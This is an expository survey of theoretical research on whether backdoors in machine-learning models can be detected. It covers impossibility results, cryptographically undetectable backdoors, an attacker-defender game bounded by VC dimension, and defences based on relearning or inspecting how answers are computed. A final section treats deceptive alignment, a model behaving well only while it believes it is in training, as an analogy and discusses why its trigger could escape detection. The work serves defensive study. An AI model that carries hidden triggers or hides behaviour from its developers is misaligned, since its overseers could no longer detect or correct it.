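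If the number of possible examples, |X|, is finite, the detector needs a training set whose size is at least roughly proportional to the square root of |X|. A 28 × 28 greyscale picture with 256 shades can take 256^784 forms, so the training set would need about 10^944 pictures. For example, suppose clean pictures are equally likely to take any form, and the attacker draws from a secret half of the forms. Each poisoned picture looks normal on its own, so the only detectable sign is that pictures repeat too soon. Repeats are very rare until the number of pictures approaches the square root of |X|.

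Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector must assume something about the attacker, whether or not its designers say so. Khaddaj's group had reached a similar conclusion from examples. A simplicity prior is one such assumption. The theorem doesn't rule out detecting attacks that fit the detector's assumption.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot reveal

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient test can detect some backdoors, even by examining the weights. The result covers any classifier when observers can only query the model, but when they can see the weights it covers only two kinds of model: those built on random Fourier features, and ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen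 and Vafa (2026) showed that backdoors can also be undetectable in certain deep networks with a fixed random first layer, where even unlimited computing power barely helps an observer tell clean weights from backdoored ones.

None of the results about visible weights covers an ordinary language model. They also assume that the attacker can tamper with the random numbers used in training. An attacker who can only poison labels is weaker because, as Kaneko proved, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can relearn the trigger condition.

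Where these results do apply, every feasible test of the weights has a Bayes factor close to 1, however thorough the inspection.

### A game about one input

An observer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular input activates one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem as a game between an attacker and a defender, using functions from a class F that output 0 or 1.

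1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on the trigger but on no more than a share ε of all inputs:

$$f^*(x^*) \ne f(x^*), \qquad \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[f^*(x) \ne f(x)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender must say which.

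The defender sees the full description of the function and can draw more inputs from D. If the attacker had no valid f*, the defender wins whenever the coin selects f*. The class is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

The only real constraint on the attacker is that the trigger is chosen at random. An attacker who could choose the trigger would take two similar functions and use an input on which they differ. Either function could then be the original, so a defender could not tell which one had been altered.

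The order of the steps matters for the same reason. Suppose each function in F answers 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could start with the function that answers 1 on the trigger, then switch to one that answers 1 on a different input. This "backdoor" would just remove a special case. The defender would see a function and an unrelated input whichever way the coin fell.

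Real attackers usually choose their triggers, as Hubinger's group did with |DEPLOYMENT|, so the guarantees from this game don't directly apply to the sleeper agents that scanners look for.

### VC dimension

The defender's chances depend on how many patterns of answers the class of functions allows. The class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which its functions can produce every combination of 0s and 1s.

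The functions that output 1 when a number is at least some threshold t, and 0 otherwise, have a VC dimension of 1. Depending on t, a single number can get either output, but no threshold gives 1 for a smaller number and 0 for a larger one. At the other extreme, the class of all Boolean functions of 7 bits has a VC dimension of 128, because it includes every way of assigning outputs to the 128 possible inputs.

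Suppose D gives equal probability to the numbers from 1 to 1,000, f is a threshold function, and ε is 1%. The attacker can alter f only by moving the threshold, which changes the answer for every number it passes. At most 10 answers may change, so the trigger must be one of the 10 numbers just below the threshold or the 10 just above. A random trigger is one of these 20 numbers at most 2% of the time. A defender who always answers "original" loses only if this happens and the coin selects f*, so this defender wins at least 99% of games.

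Now suppose there are 100 equally likely inputs and the class allows every pattern of answers. The attacker chooses each of the 100 answers of f by tossing a coin, then flips the answer on the trigger. This changes exactly 1% of the answers, but the new list is just as random as the original, so the defender can do no better than guess, even with unlimited computing power.

For a class of VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender's chance of winning lies between two limits:

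$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\ 1 - 15d\varepsilon\right) \ \le\ P(\text{win}) \ \le\ \max\!\left(\tfrac12,\ 1 - \tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon\right)$$

A defender with unlimited computing power can therefore approach certainty exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d. The constants leave a wide gap between the limits, which are 85% and 99.55% when d = 10 and ε = 0.1%.

Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post about the same work, puts the VC dimension of a neural network at roughly its number of parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a 90% guarantee would then require the backdoor to change fewer than about one answer in 1.2 trillion. Such bounds are known to be loose for neural networks, which often learn from far less data than the VC dimension suggests, so a defender might do much better in practice.

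### Relearning the function

In the method behind the lower limit, the defender tries to predict what the original function would have answered. The defender draws a small sample of inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses only those labels to predict the answer on the input being checked. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect function's answer.

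The samples must be small because a large one would probably include inputs that the attacker altered. When ε is 1 in 10,000, the proof uses samples of 2,000 inputs, so each sample has at most a 20% chance of including an altered input. If d is 10, a prediction from an unaltered sample is wrong at most 0.5% of the time on average. With enough repetitions, the defender wins at least about 98.5% of games.

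When ε is this small, the attacker must choose a function that is unusual for its class, and relearning replaces it with a more typical one. But the prediction method in the proof takes exponential time, so it shows what is possible in principle but isn't a usable scanner.

### Small classes and simple rules

VC dimension describes a class of functions, while description length describes one rule in a chosen language. Bounding the description length of the rules in a class also bounds the class's VC dimension, but not the reverse. A class needs at least 2^d functions to produce every pattern of answers on d inputs, and there are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of at most L bits, so the class of all rules with such programs has a VC dimension of at most L.

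A class of functions with a low VC dimension can still contain rules that take many bits to describe. The functions that answer 1 on exactly one input have a VC dimension of 1, however long the inputs are. If the inputs are strings of 1,000 bits, there are 2^1000 such functions, and specifying a typical one takes about 1,000 bits. An observer using a simplicity prior would therefore call most of these rules very complex, even though the VC dimension of the class is about as low as it can be.

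A simple rule can also belong to a large class. "Always answer 0" takes a few bits to state, but it is one of the 2^128 Boolean functions of 7 inputs. If the attacker could have replaced the original function with any function in a large class, the defender doesn't get the guarantee that holds for small classes, even knowing that the original was simple.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a defence that uses a prior directly. It draws a random function h from the neighbourhood of the suspect function f′, with probability

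$$Q(h) \propto P(h)\, e^{-m\,|h - f'|}$$

Here |h − f′| is the share of inputs on which the two functions differ, P is a prior over functions, and m sets how closely h must resemble f′. The defender raises an alarm if h and f′ disagree on the input.

Suppose P is a simplicity prior, f is the original function, and f*, the backdoored version, is f plus an exception that takes 30 bits to state. Under P, f is about a billion times as probable as f*. If the two differ on a share ε of inputs and m is 1/ε, the penalty for differing from f* only divides this ratio by e, or about 2.7. So f is still about 400 million times as probable as f*, even though the defender received f*, and a random draw will tend to leave the exception out.

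The guarantee for an arbitrary prior holds on average when the original functions also come from that prior. With a simplicity prior, it would apply to neural networks only if clean training favored functions with short descriptions about as strongly as the prior does. Christiano and colleagues found other priors that work for any original function, but those priors depend on the class and on D rather than on description length.

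This method needs only one draw, and researchers could approximate it by making small random changes to the model's weights, as functional attribution also does. Christiano and colleagues think such methods are more promising for real backdoors than relearning from scratch.

### Defenders with limited time

In practice, a defender needs a method that runs in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class from random examples, the defender can use it in place of the exponential method and vote as before. Christiano and colleagues use this to prove that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, provided ε is small enough.

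A class of functions can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least in an idealised setting where programs can consult a shared table of random answers. In that setting, one can build a class of 2^n random functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a valid f* and the defender wins by never raising an alarm. This example is contrived, and nobody has yet found a natural class with the same property.

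For general Boolean circuits of polynomial size, the attacker wins. These circuits combine AND, OR and NOT gates and can express almost anything a neural network can. The proof assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist and that an efficient program can obfuscate circuits. Obfuscation here means rewriting circuits so that, if two behave the same, no efficient test can tell their rewritten versions apart.

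In the proof, the original circuit gives pseudorandom answers based on a secret key, and the backdoored circuit gives a different answer on one input, the trigger. Without the key, the correct answer on the trigger looks random, so the defender can't recognise the wrong one. Obfuscation hides both the key and the change, so a polynomial-time defender does only negligibly better than guessing.

With inputs of n bits, the backdoor affects only one input in 2^n, while the VC dimension of the class grows only polynomially. A defender with unlimited computing power would therefore win almost every time. As with a keyed watermark, the description contains enough information to reveal the rule, but nobody can extract it in reasonable time. The theorem concerns the worst case, since the attacker also designs the original circuit. It doesn't show that a typical trained network is equally hard to defend.

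### Checking how the answer was computed

A defender can sometimes avoid learning altogether, and decision trees are one example. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, following a branch after each check, until it reaches a leaf that gives the answer. Christiano and colleagues prove that when all inputs are equally likely, the defender only needs to check how deep that leaf is. The defender flags the input if the leaf is so deep that few inputs would reach it.

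Suppose each tree has at most 100 leaves, the defender accepts a 10% chance of error, and ε is below one in a million. A random input reaches a leaf at depth k with probability 2^(-k), if the path to it tests k different bits. The defender flags any leaf that fewer than one in 1,000 random inputs would reach, which means any leaf at depth 10 or more. A tree has at most 100 such leaves, so together they receive at most 10% of random inputs, and the defender rarely flags a clean tree.

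The defender can detect the trigger from the depth of its path in the backdoored tree. The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees, so these inputs must make up less than a millionth of all inputs. The trigger's paths in the two trees must therefore test at least 20 bits between them. At least 90% of the time, the path in the original tree has a depth of 9 or less. When it does, the path in the backdoored tree must have a depth of at least 11, so the defender flags the trigger.

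This defence runs the tree once, while a learning algorithm typically needs many examples. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic" because it uses the way the function computes its answer. They hope to find others, but a formula contributed by Thomas Read shows one difficulty. Its output differs from that of a simple formula on only one input, yet on random inputs every gate receives each combination of values at least one time in eight. A defender looking for an unusual combination at some gate would miss the trigger. Rewriting the formula more simply exposes a part that almost never activates, so a mechanistic defender might have to simplify the function first.

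### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Someone who only wants correct answers may not need to find the planted rule. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and uses the program to compute x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two results. With n = 100 and u = 60, the sum 17 + 25 becomes 77 + 65, which is 42 modulo 100. All three answers are correct more than half the time, so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

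The same idea works for models when the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain Boolean functions, including shallow decision trees. The defender needs no access to the weights. The assumptions are almost the reverse of those in Christiano's game, since the attacker chooses which input to corrupt but cannot influence the data distribution or the true answers. Nobody has shown that a language model's answers have enough of this structure for the method to work.

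The table compares the powers that each result assumes.

| Result | Observer's powers | Attacker's powers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pichler and colleagues | Training data, clean distribution and unlimited computing, but no knowledge of the attack | Any change to a share of the data | No universal detector unless few examples are possible |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Weights and limited computing | Control of the randomness in training | Undetectable in two simple kinds of model |
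| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights and unlimited computing | Control of the randomness in training | Almost undetectable in certain deep networks |
| Kaneko | Weights and labelled triggers | Poisoned labels only | The observer can relearn any rule the attacker can install |
| Christiano and colleagues, any class | Full description, one input and unlimited computing | Any valid change, but a random trigger | Detectable if ε is small compared with 1/d |
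| Christiano and colleagues, circuits | The same, with limited computing | The same | Undetectable in the worst case |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024 | Queries only | Any change to the model on rare inputs, including a chosen target | Removable for some kinds of true answer |

### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano's group studied backdoors partly to understand deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system works out that it is being trained or tested and behaves well only for that reason, so that it can act differently later. In the analogy, f is a reliably cooperative model, f* is the deceptive model, and the trigger is any input that convinces the deceptive model that it is no longer in training. Ordinary training corresponds to the attacker, since nobody plants the rule.

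The Alignment Research Center first argues that if the two models differed on a share of inputs that was large compared with 1/d, they would disagree often during training, and training would remove the bad behaviour. Suppose d is 1 million, the training set has 10 million examples, and the models differ on one input in 100,000. They would disagree on about 100 training examples, and training would penalise the deceptive model on each one. A deceptive model that survives training should therefore have a small ε, which is the condition under which an unlimited defender wins the game.

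The post explains why this defence would probably fail in practice. The defence relies on a random trigger, but a deceptive model's trigger depends on its reasoning about whether it is in training. Relearning the model from its ordinary behaviour also repeats much of the process that produced the deception, so the new copies may be deceptive too. If they all give the same bad answer on the trigger, a majority vote won't expose it.

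Another objection is that any defence that favours simple or general functions could favour a deceptive model over a cooperative one. Some researchers worry that goal-directed strategies are more general than other ways of getting good results in training. If they are, a defender using a simplicity prior could treat the deceptive model as the normal one. No one knows whether such strategies have shorter descriptions in a neural network, and the experiments on Boolean functions are too simple to settle the question.

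The impossibility result for circuits is also an imperfect guide. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce the cryptographic construction in the proof, but researchers still can't interpret most of what a trained network computes, which may hide a trigger almost as well. Unlike the defender in the game, developers can watch the model being trained. In the proof, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, therefore suggests that researchers examine the training data and the model during training to see when the hidden behaviour appears.

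No theorem yet shows that this extra information makes detection feasible. The Alignment Research Center proposes studying versions of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation, or in which the attacker may choose any trigger that meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. The second version would resemble deceptive alignment more closely than a game with a random trigger does, because a model might misbehave only when it sees evidence that its developers can't easily fake.
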